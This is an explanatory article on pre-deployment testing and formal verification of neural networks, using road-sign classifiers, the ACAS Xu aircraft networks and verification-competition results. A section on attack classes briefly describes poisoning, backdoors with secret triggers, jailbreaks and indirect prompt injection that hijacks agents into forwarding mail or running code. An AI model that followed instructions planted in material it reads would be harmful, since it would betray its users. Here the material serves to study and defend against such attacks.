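# Verifying and Testing AI Systems for Vulnerabilities Before Deployment, and What Policy Requires

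## What it means to verify and test an AI system

Verifying and testing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means checking, before it goes into use, that it does what it should and has no flaw an attacker could exploit. The system's makers, outside laboratories, government institutes and regulators each do some of this work. The systems range from small networks that perform a single task to large language models, which produce text and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. AI testers have taken much of their vocabulary from engineers, who have long checked bridges and aircraft software before use, but AI systems behave differently from bridges and ordinary programs.

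### Why reading the code is not enough

An ordinary program is a list of instructions written by a person. In the software of a lift, a reviewer can find the line that keeps the doors shut while the lift moves and judge whether it is correct. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which contain no such line. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. In a common design, each step multiplies the incoming numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, replaces negative sums with zero and passes everything on to the next step. Programmers write the code for this arithmetic, but a training procedure sets the weights, adjusting up to billions of them until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. The same code with different weights could recognise road signs or sort X-rays. A reviewer therefore learns very little about the system's behaviour from the code,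 and the weights are an enormous table of decimals that is hard to interpret.

The US standards agency NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI, AI 100-2. In the current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note that organisations can often audit open-source software for security holes but may be unable to audit a model's weights in the same way. They add that designers can often prove a cryptographic scheme is secure under certain conditions, but that no comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use. Developers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work, and a new kind of attack may defeat them.

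### The basic terms, on a road sign

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, and on which inputs. Suppose a car maker wants a camera and a neural network to recognise road signs. A specification might list 1,000 photographs of stop signs and require the network to answer "stop" for each one, and for every image that differs from one of them by at most one step of brightness in each pixel. "The car should recognise stop signs" would be too vague. *Verification* means checking that the network meets the specification. A *counterexample* is an input on which the network violates it.

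*Validation* checks whether the system and its specification suit the real use. The car maker's specification does badly here because it leaves out snow, signs half hidden by a branch, and anything a passer-by might stick on a sign. Even if the network met the specification in full, the car could still fail to stop at a junction.

Stickers on a road sign, unlike snow, may be put there deliberately. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that someone can exploit to make a system act against its owner's or users' interests. In a well-known attack described by Vassilev and colleagues, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs to make a classifier, a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of categories, misclassify them. An input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong is an *adversarial example*.

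How much the stickers matter depends on the *threat model*, a statement of who might attack, what they can see and change, and what they want. The car maker's might describe someone who can reach the sign but not the car's software, and who wants the car not to stop. A different threat model might include a supplier who handles the training photographs. Vassilev and colleagues also classify attackers by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data, while a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and look at the answers. Grey-box attackers fall in between and might, for example, know the architecture but not the weights. Full knowledge is a very strong assumption, but testers make it to learn what the worst possible adversary could do. Without a threat model, the claim that a system "resists attack" is close to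 meaningless because it could refer to any of these attackers.

### Three kinds of evidence

The car maker's specification covers far more images than anyone can test. A small grey picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 pixels. If each pixel can go one step darker, stay as it is or go one step lighter, that one picture has 3 to the power of 1,024 possible versions, a number with 489 digits.

*Formal verification* avoids this problem by working with ranges of values instead of single images. It mathematically proves that a specification holds for every input in a stated set. If a pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and its weight is 2, its contribution lies between 0.8 and 1.2 for every image in the set. A verification tool carries such ranges through the whole network. If the final ranges guarantee that "stop" outscores every other answer, the proof is complete and the set contains no counterexample.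 The result depends on the tool's *soundness*, meaning that whatever it reports as proved is true, and it covers nothing outside the set. Formal methods have a long history in avionics and cryptography, but Vassilev and colleagues report that their high cost has largely confined them to applications where regulation requires them. Applying them to today's large models, whose makers also change the code often, needs more research. Proofs do exist for small networks, and the classic example is an aircraft collision-avoidance network.

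Testers can establish a statistical bound on how often an AI system fails. They draw inputs at random from a population, count the failures, and conclude with a stated confidence that the failure rate in that population is below some figure. They do not need access to the weights, and the mathematics is the same for a network of any size. The bound limits how common failures are but does not show that there are none.

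The third kind of evidence comes from people or programs that try to make the system fail. This is usually called *red teaming* when they act as attackers. One counterexample is enough to show that the system can fail, because anyone can examine it and run it again. If they find none, the result is much harder to interpret, because it shows only that these testers found nothing with the time and access they had.

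Testing a defence only against weak attacks can reveal little about its security. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have repeatedly published defences against adversarial examples after trying them only against fairly weak attacks, and that stronger attacks have then broken them. One pair of researchers bypassed ten published methods for detecting such examples, and another team later got round 13 published defences. Vassilev and colleagues recommend adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with the particular defence in mind.

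### How much a clean run shows

The simplest statistical bound takes three lines of algebra. Let *p* be the fraction of stop signs that the network gets wrong, and let testers draw *n* signs at random and independently. The chance that all *n* come out right is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have a chance of only 5%:

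(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were 0.1% or higher, there would be at most a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 tests. The 95% bound is 3 divided by the number of tests. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, which raises the bound to roughly 0.15% for the same 3,000 tests.

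Doctors have used this rule for decades. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero, and stated it for samples of more than 30 patients. The rule can mislead when some events go undetected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for reviewing the harms of treatments, tells reviewers who find zero events to ask how thorough the detection methods were. If the car maker's test set-up detects only half of the network's mistakes, the bound doubles to 0.2%.

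Drug-safety specialists also apply the rule to subgroups of patients, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If only 60 of the 3,000 road-sign photographs were taken at night, the bound for night driving is 3/60, or 5%, even though the overall bound is 0.1%.

Showing that failures are very rare takes a very large number of tests. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate their safety through test-driving alone. That would have taken the fleets of that time tens and sometimes hundreds of years. One of the figures follows from the 3/*n* rule, since three divided by 275 million is 1.09 per 100 million. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a trade-press article on the report,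 explains that the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatal failure to show, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not supply enough evidence.

### When someone chooses the inputs

This arithmetic assumes that the inputs in use arrive in the same way as the inputs in the test, and an attacker breaks that assumption. Suppose one sticker pattern in a billion makes the network mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. A test of three thousand random patterns has about three chances in a million of including that one, so it will almost certainly find no failures. The bound of 0.1% is still correct, because the true failure rate on random patterns is far lower. But an attacker who finds the pattern can put it on every stop sign in a town, and the failure rate for cars there will be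 close to 100%.

Attackers can find such a pattern more easily than the odds suggest because they can direct their search. With white-box access, they can calculate which small changes push the network towards the wrong answer, and make those changes. With black-box access, they can use the system's answers to guide the search. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box techniques typically need under 1,000 queries, fewer than the 3,000 random tests that found nothing. Attackers can also train a substitute model, develop an attack on it, and try that attack on the real target, where it often works.

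Vassilev and colleagues report a theoretical result that if a language model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, prompts exist that will trigger it. Training that makes harmful answers very rare may therefore produce an excellent statistical bound on how often they occur and still leave prompts for an attacker to find. The researchers see value in adversarial testing, because it can close off many routes of attack and raise the effort of a successful one beyond what most would-be attackers can manage. But they think organisations that build models with potentially harmful capabilities, or that trust models with high-stakes decisions, may need other measures as well.

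A proof holds for every input in the set, however the input was chosen, but it doesn't cover inputs outside the set. The car maker's specification includes only changes of one step in brightness, so the proof does not cover stickers, which change a few pixels by much more.

### The main classes of attack

Vassilev and colleagues separate predictive AI, which classifies or estimates, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. For predictive systems, they describe evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Generative systems are also open to poisoning and privacy attacks, and attackers may aim to misuse them as well.

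**Evasion** means altering an input while the system is in use. The stickers are an example, and criminals have tried cruder versions on a large scale. In the second half of 2020, the face-recognition service ID.me, which several US state agencies used to check identities, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification steps, some with masks or deepfakes. Attackers evaded a commercial phishing-page detector by cropping, masking and blurring images. A tester who runs only mathematically refined attacks may therefore miss the cruder ones that people actually use.

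**Poisoning** attacks a system during training, for example by slipping wrongly labelled stop signs into the car maker's photographs. In 2016, Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after less than 24 hours because users had poisoned it through the Twitter conversations it kept learning from. Developers of large models collect training material from all over the web, and nobody controls all of it. Poisoning can also plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger, which random tests are unlikely to contain.

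**Privacy** attacks extract information about the training data or the model. An attacker may work out whether a particular person's record was in the training set. If the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, that alone reveals the person's diagnosis. An attacker may also reconstruct details of the model from its answers, often as a first step, because knowing the architecture and weights makes stronger white-box attacks possible.

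**Misuse** covers attempts to get around the restrictions that a generative model's owner has placed on it. These restrictions are a kind of *safeguard*, a measure such as a filter or refusal training meant to stop the model from giving harmful help. A *jailbreak* uses prompts to defeat them. Someone who can retrain the model may be able to remove the refusals altogether. The attacker is usually the user, and the person harmed may have no connection with the system.

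One technique, which Vassilev and colleagues call indirect prompt injection, serves several of these aims. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on through the same channel, so a sentence an attacker puts in an email or on a web page can act as a command. The technique is most serious when used against an *agent*, a system that uses a model to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. *Agent hijacking* means making an agent follow instructions hidden in material it reads, which could lead it to forward private mail or run an attacker's code.

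### Flaws in an AI, and an AI that finds flaws

Policy texts use "testing for vulnerabilities" to mean either searching for flaws in an AI system or measuring how well an AI model can find flaws in somebody else's software. At the car maker, the first would mean trying to fool the sign classifier with stickers. The second would mean giving a language model the code that controls the brakes and counting the security holes it finds.

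If testers find many holes in the sign classifier, it is a bad product, and the maker should repair it or hold it back. But if a model finds many holes in the brake code, the model is capable. The car maker would want to use that model before launch, and a criminal would want it too, so the main question is who gets access and whether defenders get it first. Neither result predicts the other. A model that is bad at hacking may still be very easy to hijack, and one that is very good at it may resist every known jailbreak.

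NIST covers attacks on AI systems in its AI 100-2 taxonomy, where Vassilev and colleagues refer readers to separate draft guidance on the risk that people misuse a model's own capabilities. That guidance includes evaluations before deployment. The two subjects overlap at a model's safeguards, because a jailbreak does more damage when the model is better at hacking. The distinction matters for reading the US order on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because a test of a model's hacking ability does not show whether the model itself is secure.

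## Proving properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft comes near, it advises a left turn, a right turn, or no turn. Researchers built an early prototype of the system from small neural networks, which have since become one of the most popular test cases for formal verification. They suit this use because each network has only five inputs, all physical quantities, so engineers can specify the right advice for many situations in advance.

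### From a lookup table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu computed the best advice for a very large number of encounters and stored it in a table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that this table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a concern given the limited hardware certified for aircraft. A set of neural networks that approximates the table takes up less than 3 megabytes.

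Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction in which the intruder lies, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn is necessary), weak left and weak right (turns at 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (turns at 3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. It chooses among 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time left before the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values that the designers picked, from 0 to 100 seconds).

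Each network has six layers of 50 neurons between its inputs and outputs. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and then applies the *rectified linear unit*, ReLU(*z*) = max(*z*, 0), which replaces a negative sum with zero. With 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights, each network is much smaller than a language model.

Earlier tests of the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues consider this insufficient for the networks, because the inputs vary continuously and a wrong advisory could lie between any two simulated points.

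### Two of the ten properties

The specification consists of ten properties, each of which sets limits on the inputs and states what must then be true of the scores. Under Property 3, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the user's own aircraft (the ownship). Property 8 applies when the previous advisory was "weak left", the aircraft will lose vertical separation in 100 seconds, and the intruder is behind and to the right, flying in nearly the same direction. The network must then either continue with "weak left" or advise "clear of conflict".

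| | Property 3 | Property 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance *ρ*, in feet | 1,500 ≤ *ρ* ≤ 1,800 | 0 ≤ *ρ* ≤ 60,760 |
| Direction of the intruder *θ*, in radians | −0.06 ≤ *θ* ≤ 0.06 | −π ≤ *θ* ≤ −0.75π |
| Intruder's relative heading *ψ*, in radians | *ψ* ≥ 3.10 | −0.1 ≤ *ψ* ≤ 0.1 |
| Ownship speed, in feet per second | at least 980 | 600 to 1,200 |
| Intruder speed, in feet per second | at least 960 | 600 to 1,200 |
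| Required output | "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score | "weak left" or "clear of conflict" has the lowest score |

A counterexample is an input that falls within the input limits but violates the output requirement. A verification tool searches for one and proves the property if it shows that none exists.

### What the first tool proved, refuted and left open

Katz and colleagues wrote a tool called Reluplex and used it to check all ten properties. Some properties apply to most of the 45 networks and others to only one, so there were 171 pairs of a property and a network to check.

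| Property | Requirement, in short | Proved | Refuted | Unfinished | Time for finished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays under a threshold | 41 | 0 | 4 | 4.6 days |
| 2 | Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" never scores worst | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 hours |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 hours |
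| 4 | Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | Near intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 hours |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 days |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 hours |
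| 9 | Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 hours |
| 10 | Far-away intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 hours |

Reluplex proved 130 combinations, refuted 36 and ran out of time on five. Of the refutations, 35 were failures of Property 2 and turned out to be harmless. They arose because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues decided that this behaviour was acceptable. The fault was therefore in the property, which required something the engineers did not need, and they found that out only by looking at the counterexamples. Judging whether a property is the right one to require is validation in the sense of the previous section, and no proof tool can do it.

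The counterexample to Property 8 was a real defect, an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network.

The researchers also searched one network for adversarial examples around five arbitrary inputs. At one of these, shifting each input value by at most 0.05 could change the advisory, but they proved that shifts of up to 0.025 never change it. At another, they proved that even shifts of up to 0.1 never change the advisory, and the proof took four hours. These guarantees hold only around the chosen inputs. A guarantee for all inputs at once requires analysing two copies of the network side by side, which Reluplex could do only for small networks.

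### Why the search is hard

The ReLUs make verification difficult. Fixing in advance which neurons receive a positive sum and which a negative one would reduce the network to linear equations, and a standard algorithm called the simplex method could then check the property quickly. But each of the 300 ReLUs can be in either state, which gives 2^300 combinations, a 91-digit number.

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear limits on inputs and outputs is *NP-complete*, so a shortcut that removes this problem in general is unlikely. Every known algorithm for NP-complete problems takes exponentially growing time in the worst case. Checking a proposed input is easy and only requires running the network on it. To show that finding one is hard, they turned a well-known logic puzzle into a network.

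In the puzzle, called 3-SAT, one must choose true or false for a set of variables so that every clause in a list has at least one true item out of three. Write true as 1 and false as 0. A single ReLU can check a clause with items *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃:

*c* = 1 − ReLU(1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ − *q*₃)

*c* is 0 if all three items are 0, and exactly 1 if one or more are 1. The network adds up the results for all the clauses, and the puzzle has a solution exactly when that sum can equal the number of clauses. Extra ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A fast method for verifying every ReLU network would therefore also solve every 3-SAT puzzle fast, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

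NP-completeness describes the worst case, and the aircraft networks are often easier to verify. Reluplex extends the simplex method. It stores the values before and after each ReLU as two separate variables, lets them be inconsistent temporarily, and repairs the inconsistencies one by one. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing the same neuron five times. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs settled all the others. On eight simpler test questions with a four-hour limit, Reluplex answered each within 93 seconds, while the best of five general-purpose solvers answered three. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

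### Intervals, lines and branches

Most of the strongest tools today compute bounds by carrying ranges of values through the network, as in the road-sign example. For Property 5, which requires "strong right", a tool can subtract the score for "strong right" from each of the other four scores. If it can show that all four differences stay above zero, it has proved the property.

A very small network shows how tools obtain such bounds. It has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1, and one output:

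*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

One of the two terms is always zero, so *y* is the distance between *x*₁ and *x*₂. Its largest possible value is 1, for example at *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0. Suppose the specification is that *y* must never exceed 1.5. This property is true, but a tool has to prove it without using the fact that one term is always zero.

**Interval bounds** are the simplest method. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1, as does the ReLU of *x*₂ − *x*₁. Adding the two ranges gives a *y* between 0 and 2, which is correct but too loose to prove the property. The first term reaches 1 only when *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0, and the second only when *x*₁ is 0 and *x*₂ is 1. Interval arithmetic treats the terms as independent, so its bound includes the impossible case where both equal 1. This failure to prove the property does not mean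 that the network violates it.

**Linear relaxation** keeps track of the connection. In place of the bent ReLU curve, the tool uses a straight line that never falls below it. For *z* between −1 and 1, that line runs from 0 at the left end to 1 at the right end:

ReLU(*z*) ≤ (*z* + 1)/2

Now let *z* be *x*₁ − *x*₂. The other term is ReLU(−*z*), and the same line gives at most (−*z* + 1)/2 for it. Adding the two:

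*y* ≤ (*z* + 1)/2 + (−*z* + 1)/2 = 1

The *z* cancels out, and the bound is exact. The tool has proved that *y* stays below 1.5. In general, for *z* between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, the line is *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*).

Linear relaxation is rarely exact in a larger network. At *z* = 0, the line is at 0.5 but the true ReLU is 0, and such gaps carry over from each layer to the next. After six layers, the bounds may again be too loose to prove anything.

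**Branch and bound** removes the gaps by dividing the problem into cases. In the example, the tool can split on the sign of *x*₁ − *x*₂. If *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, the first ReLU passes its input through and the second gives zero, so *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1. Otherwise, *y* = *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is also at most 1. Both ReLUs are linear in each case, so even plain intervals give the exact answer.

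A real tool first calculates bounds for the whole problem and splits it into branches only if those bounds are inconclusive. It discards every branch in which it has proved the property and splits the rest further, either on the state of a ReLU or by dividing the input ranges. Meanwhile, it tests individual inputs to look for a counterexample. With enough time, this process can prove or disprove any property of this kind for a ReLU network, since a branch in which every ReLU has a fixed state is an ordinary linear problem. In the worst case there are still 2^300 branches, so it is important to have good bounds, which let the tool discard large parts of the search early.

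### From days to under two minutes

An annual competition for neural network verifiers now uses the same ten properties as a routine test. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 186 combinations of property and network, a number that high because the organisers check the first four properties on all 45 networks. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, each tool had 116 seconds per combination, which limited the whole set to six hours.

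Three tools solved all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47. The set includes the five combinations that Reluplex could not solve. Part of the gain comes from hardware, since two of the tools used a graphics processor and the third, nnenum, had 64 virtual processors. The methods changed too. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on branch and bound combined with linear bounds computed on graphics processors.

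A fast answer is useful only if the tool is sound, and rounding errors can make it unsound. Computers usually store decimals with limited precision and round after each operation. Reluplex checked its accumulated rounding error after every 5,000 of its main calculation steps and partly restarted the calculation when the error grew too large. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this increases confidence but does not guarantee soundness. Exact arithmetic would have guaranteed it but required at least ten times the computing time. Eight years later, rounding still caused problems in the competition, where some counterexamples violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another.

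One remedy is for the verifier to record a proof of its result that a separate, simpler program can check. These proofs can be very long. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, a 2026 conference paper, presents a way to remove unnecessary steps from them. Its best algorithm made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer.

### A proof about the network is not a proof about the flight

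Even a sound proof of all ten properties would not show that the aircraft avoid each other. For example, two aircraft approaching each other at 980 and 960 feet per second close a gap of 1,800 feet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship sideways by little more than 20 feet. If the aircraft are at the same height, the turn will come too late even if the network satisfies Property 3 on every input.

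Properties of this kind are *open-loop*, meaning they concern a single run of the network. In flight, the system runs every second. The network gives an advisory, the aircraft turns, and the turn changes the distance and angles that become the inputs for the next run, possibly on a different one of the 45 networks. *Closed-loop* verification covers this whole cycle, including the equations of motion. Its specification concerns the flight itself, for example that two aircraft at the same height never come within 500 feet of each other. Aviation engineers count coming that close as a near mid-air collision.

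Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, applied this test to the prototype networks. They assumed perfect sensors, an ownship that followed every advisory at once, and an intruder that flew straight ahead at constant speed. A system that fails under these easy conditions cannot be safe under harder ones.

The two researchers worked backwards from near collisions. They divided all possible near collisions into about 1.27 million groups and calculated, second by second, where the aircraft in each group could have been before. At every step they kept only positions in which the networks would have given the necessary advisory. If they reached a point where the aircraft were still out of range of each other, they had found a complete flight from a normal start to a near collision. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid to keep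 the number of cases finite. They then replayed each suspicious flight on the original networks without rounding.

Bak and Tran usually confirmed a near collision within a minute. In one case, the ownship was slow, the intruder was fast, and the first turn came too late. In a worse case, the ownship was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back in. In a third, the advisory flipped from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the near collision. At that moment, the intruder passed directly behind the ownship, where the direction input jumps from −π to π although the real position hardly changes. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the failure.

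Random simulation would have had trouble finding many of these flights. Bak and Tran also simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. With both aircraft at the same height, each batch contained 17 near collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. With changing heights, the average fell to 0.07 per batch, so most batches would have contained none. Almost all the near collisions in these simulations involved a very slow ownship and a very fast intruder. With changing heights, the fastest ownship in any of them flew at 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a near collision with the ownship flying at 964 feet per second.

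The proofs of safety hold only under narrow conditions and for a modified system that rounds its inputs to the grid. One proof holds for ownship speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, faster than an airliner cruises. It took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. Another took about a minute and holds for a single pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder.

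### Closed-loop tools in 2026

Other tools work forwards from a box of possible situations. They bound the network's output over the entire box, move the box according to the equations of motion, and repeat. If none of the boxes touches the unsafe region, no flight that starts in the first box can reach it. The weakness is that every bound is slightly too wide, and the excess accumulates from step to step.

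*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools on 12 problems. One problem involves VerticalCAS, a system related to ACAS Xu that tells a pilot to climb or descend. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, each with five layers of 20 neurons. At the start, the ownship is 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and descending towards its altitude. The ownship must be more than 100 feet above or below the intruder at each of the next ten seconds, whatever acceleration the pilot chooses from a permitted set.

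Three of the tools were run on this problem, but none covered every combination of the pilot's choices. All three covered the case where the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, and two also covered the case where the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closest together. With the middle choice, all three verified the system for initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. With the worst choice, the two tools could verify only the slowest descent. Every run took less than half a second.

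These violations are weaker evidence against the networks than they seem. The strongest permitted pull-up is a third of gravity. An ownship that starts 129 feet above the intruder and descends at 28.5 feet per second will be 106 feet above it after one second and 93 feet after two, even if the pilot pulls up that hard from the start. No network could have met the requirement from that starting point. A violation also doesn't mean the aircraft nearly collided, because they start 25 seconds apart horizontally and the test ends after ten. As with Property 2, someone has to examine the counterexample before deciding what is at fault.

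The result can also depend on how engineers model the control loop. On a problem in which a network balances a pendulum, three tools verified the controller and the fourth, immrax, refuted it. The first three modelled a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds, as the problem specifies. Immrax can only handle a controller that reacts continuously, and under that assumption the pendulum reaches the safe range too late.

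Closed-loop tools also handle much smaller networks than open-loop tools do. Sasaki and colleagues note that no controller in the competition has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and that the tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025. For a small four-rotor drone, the tool CORA finished the proof in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach needed almost an hour and had to split the starting box into 1,024 pieces, while JuliaReach succeeded only with starting ranges a hundredth as wide. Nobody has yet solved the spacecraft docking problem. Its controller has two layers of 256 neurons and the simulated flights look stable, but CORA's boxes quickly grew too large to rule anything out.

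## How far proofs reach: the neural network verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, an annual contest that uses the aircraft networks as a routine test, also includes much larger networks. It grew out of a 2019 workshop, according to the organisers' website, VNN-COMP. All tools are tested on the same problems, using machines that cost the same to rent, so the results give a fair picture of what verifiers can and cannot prove. Seven tools competed in 2025 and thirteen in July 2026.

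### How the scoring works

Each question in the competition, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Related instances, such as the 186 aircraft instances, form a benchmark. For each instance, a tool can report that the property holds, report that it fails and supply a counterexample, or give no answer.

A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, a wrong one costs 150, and no answer scores zero. One mistake therefore wipes out 15 correct answers. If a tool is right with probability *q*, guessing pays only when

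10*q* − 150(1 − *q*) > 0, or *q* > 150/160 ≈ 94%.

The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, which means a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

For most instances, nobody knows the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the organisers run the claimed counterexample through the network. If the output violates the property, the tool that reported a proof loses 150 points; otherwise, the tool that supplied the counterexample does. A false proof therefore goes unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample.

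### The ranking

The 2025 scores below come from Kaulen and colleagues, and the 2026 scores come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). Both sets of scores cover the main group of benchmarks, which are the ones at least half of the participants voted to include.

| Tool | Score 2025 (maximum 1,600) | Score 2026 (maximum 2,400) | Wrong answers 2026 |
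|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2,278.6 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 | 94 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 | 0 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 | 1 |
| Bright | – | 1,000.5 | 0 |
| n2v | – | 984.5 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | – | 665.3 | 14 |
| ACT | – | 650.3 | 10 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 489.3 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 450.8 | 2 |
| Agate | – | 0 | 955 |

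α,β-CROWN, the winner in both years, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main instances, or 94%. An ordinary user should expect a lower rate, because its developers proposed seven of the 24 main benchmarks and every team may tune its tool to the contest. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without branching, solved 46%, which gives some idea of how much lower the rate might be.

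An AI wrote most of Vibecheck, the runner-up. Stanley Bak, one of the two researchers who found the near collisions between simulated aircraft, built it with a colleague in two months using the coding tool Claude Code. It solved only 56 fewer instances than the winner, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

### Size matters less than kind

The overall figure of 94% does not show the large differences between benchmarks. The table shows how many instances α,β-CROWN solved on some of these benchmarks. The organisers count a counterexample as a solution, so a high share of solved instances does not mean the networks are safe. Some of the instances change from year to year.

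| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Instances 2026 | Solved 2025 | Solved 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% | 100% |
| safeNLP | Sorting sentences into two classes | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% | 100% |
| MalBeWare | Malware classification | 102,000–1.5 million | 150 | 100% | 100% |
| VGGNet16 | Image classification | 138 million | 18 | 100% | 100% |
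| ml4acopf | Predicting power-grid settings | 4,000–680,000 | 69 | 91% | 99% |
| TinyImageNet | Image classification, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 88% | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 | Image classification, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 65% | 80% |
| Traffic signs | Recognising road signs | 905,000–1.7 million | 45 | 96% | 80% |
| ViT | Image classification with transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 63% | 62% |

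The largest network, VGGNet16, has about ten thousand times as many parameters as an aircraft network, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties in 2026. Each property concerns small changes to one photograph. Some allow only one pixel to change, while others allow changes to all 150,528 colour values. When the permitted changes are small, most ReLUs stay on or stay off for every permitted image, so the tool has to split only on the few that can switch. The tools also had 20 minutes per instance on average, compared with less than two for the aircraft networks.

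The Relusplitter benchmark supports this explanation. It rewrites existing networks so that they compute exactly the same functions but have more ReLUs that can switch, which makes the same properties harder to prove. α,β-CROWN solved 78% of these instances in 2025, but it solved every instance in a smaller set in 2026.

The sets of inputs can be very small. In MetaRoom, where a network recognises objects in a room, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Proofs at this scale rule out some fragile behaviour, but a robot's camera will move much further.

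The traffic-sign results would worry the car maker in the first section. These networks store most of their numbers as +1 or −1 to save memory and energy. No tool proved any of the instances in either year. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances and left nine open.

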